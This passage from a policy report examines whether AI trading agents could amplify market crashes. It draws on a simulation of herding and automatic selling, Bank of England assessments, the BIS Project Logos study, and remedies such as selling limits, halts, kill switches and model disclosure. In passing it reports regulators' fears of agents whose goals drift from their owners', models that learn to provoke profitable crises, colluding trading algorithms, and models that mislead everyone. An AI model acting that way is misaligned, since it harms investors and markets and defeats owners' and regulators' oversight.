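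Part of the benefit therefore comes from how Kohli set up the problem. Real firms probably choose different targets already, and the more they differ, the less a rule that forces variety could add. Results for the loss-triggered rule, under which clients sell after a 15% loss on their whole portfolio, support this reading. A client with 90% in shares reaches that loss when the market falls about 17%, and one with 60% when it falls 25%, so they sell at different times anyway. When every agent used only this rule, extra variety had no reliable effect (−8%, ±12), while slower selling reduced the fall by 34%.

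The remedies also apply to everyone at once. If one platform slowed its selling alone, its rivals would sell first, at better prices, so competition would discourage firms from slowing voluntarily. Investors in the ECB's redemption game faced a similar pressure to leave before the others. Kohli left out arbitrageurs, traders who might help by buying what the agents sell or make matters worse by selling ahead of them.

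### What the Bank of England found and what it feared

The Bank of England has examined the danger repeatedly since 2025, mostly through its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the whole financial system. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) sets out the FPC's first full assessment, from April of that year. The FPC feared that investors relying on a few widely used models or data sets would take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also worried that models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

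The evidence the Bank had collected was much less worrying. Trading firms and hedge funds told the Bank that they mostly built their own models, usually with older techniques such as decision trees, and kept people involved in decisions. They had found no technique that was generally best in their experiments, so they had no strong reason to converge on one. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The FPC also thought AI could improve risk management and help fund managers offer clients more varied portfolios.

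The assessment was similar a year later, in October 2025, when Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in an April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that would threaten the system, but that the risks could grow quickly.

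In *Agents of change*, a speech that June, Breeden (2026) described the Bank's fear that agents could make a crisis worse by responding alike to the same triggers, especially if their goals had drifted from those their owners set. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

She also suggested a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. This was one of several safeguards she wanted researchers to explore, not a proposed rule. Another was to write public goals, such as a stable market, into the objectives that agents pursue.

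Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises the FPC's assessment of November 2026. The FPC was now worried about deposits as well as investments. Agents that react to the same information could move money between institutions so fast that banks and regulators would have little time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. The FPC still considered the use of agents in important financial functions limited.

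A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, published in October 2026 shows how much freedom firms give their agents:

| Type of agent | Firms reporting it |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acts within set limits | 46% |
| Acts on its own under certain conditions | 22% |
| Has broad autonomy | 2% |

These are shares of firms, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 figure, which counted uses of AI. The survey covers all kinds of financial work, so an agent that acts within set limits may be answering customers' emails rather than trading.

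The FPC has also warned that trading algorithms might collude, and Hall repeated the warning in November 2026, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

### Project Logos

None of these assessments measured how agents would behave in a crisis. To study that, the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, are working with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers.

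According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the researchers plan to compare language models with agents that follow simple rules, find out what makes agents act alike, test whether they make a crisis worse, and try ways to change their behaviour. The comparison would show whether formulas like Kohli's are a fair substitute for language models.

The project has yet to publish any findings. BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026, and Business Quarter's account of the November assessment mentions the project but gives no results. For now, the evidence on how language models behave in markets comes from academic experiments and from experiments by individual central-bank researchers, such as the herding and redemption studies.

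### Remedies and the evidence for them

Kohli's simulation shows clearly that varied models would limit the damage if one provider failed. The evidence that they would prevent a general sell-off is weak. In the same simulation, having ten equal providers made no difference to the index. In the laboratory markets of Saxena and colleagues, a mixture of six models still produced bubbles in about half the runs.

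**Limits on automatic selling.** Slower and more varied selling has the strongest results. The three remedies together reduced the 1-in-100 fall by 59% to 70% in all 14 variations of Kohli's assumptions. But all 14 come from one researcher's simulation, which used no real trading data. The events of 1987 and 2007 support the idea that forced, simultaneous selling causes the damage, but they don't show which rule would have prevented it.

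**Trading halts.** American exchanges halt trading when the market falls 7% in a day. Kohli's simulation included this rule, but it seldom mattered because most of the falls that agents caused were far smaller. Kohli's cap on agents' trading acts earlier, but the strictest version was in force on 54% of days, which would make it a routine restriction. A looser cap, combined with slower and more varied selling, applied on only 0.7% of days.

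None of these studies tested a kill switch for AI trading. A kill switch would need a reliable way to tell which orders come from AI agents, and Business Quarter reports that institutions still have to work out how to identify which system started a transaction and on whose authority. A halt can also backfire, because traders who expect one have a reason to sell before it starts.

**Disclosure of models.** A regulator could ask firms which models they use. Kohli tested how useful this would be by simulating 240 markets with different settings and trying to forecast each market's 1-in-100 fall from measurements taken earlier. The score is the share of the variation that the forecast explains in markets not used to fit it:

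| Measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| Concentration among providers | −0.01 |
| Similarity of agents' views | 0.12 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Size of swings in agents' combined trading | 0.35 |
| Kohli's index | 0.56 |

A negative score means that the forecast did slightly worse than always guessing the average. The index combines market volatility $\sigma$, the swings in agents' combined trading $q$, an estimate of price impact $Y$, and the feedback from the first part of this section:

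$$\frac{Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{q}}{1-\kappa}$$

Leaving out the feedback gave the same score, as expected in markets where $\kappa$ stays small. The index also has an advantage over its rivals because Kohli derived it from the same price rule that generated the simulated markets, so it might do worse in real ones.

The test still suggests that regulators would learn more from what agents trade than from which models they use. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's simulated markets, the wording of the news changed which models placed the orders, which raised a similar doubt about tracking models. Regulators could collect trading totals without seeing any client's orders if each platform reported only a sum with random noise added. With 10 million clients, Kohli's cap worked as well on the noisy totals as on exact ones. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an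 extra 23% of days.

A list of models would be more useful for finding out how many firms depend on one provider. Under British law, the Treasury can designate such a provider as a critical third party, which puts it under the regulators' oversight. The parliamentary committee wanted the main AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026, but the Treasury had designated none by December 2025. The regime covers service failures and disruption, so it may not reach a model that runs normally but misleads everyone.

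### Whether there is enough AI trading to matter

All this may be premature. Only 2% of firms in the British survey reported agents with broad autonomy, and the Bank has never found AI use that threatens the system. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, because agents might go rogue and because relationships between people matter. Traders have an interest in that view, but they also know how trading desks operate.

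The amounts of money also look small. The largest digital adviser Kohli cites has $344.6 billion under advice, well under 1% of the value of the US stock market, and not all of it is in shares. Even with the simulated agents at a full 1% of the market, their 1-in-100 fall was 0.62%, less than a quarter of the standard deviation of five-day returns.

Many more people consult AI than let it trade. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. People who read a chatbot's advice and place their own orders can crowd into the same shares or believe the same false story. But they don't sell automatically, and automatic selling caused most of the market-wide falls in Kohli's simulation.

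The small numbers are a weaker argument for waiting than they seem, because price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold. In the simulation, agents with a 1% share of the market caused a fall of 0.62%, and raising their share to 15% added only 1.54 percentage points. If real markets behave this way, much of the effect would arrive while AI trading still looked minor. Kohli also found that total volatility barely changed as the agents spread, from 19.5% a year without them to 19.7% at a 15% share, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have little warning.

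The best-supported remedy does not have to wait for AI either. Funds that already adjust their holdings to volatility by rule may manage several times as much money as the largest digital adviser. Regulators could use existing trading records to study how closely those funds' rules match and how quickly the funds sell.
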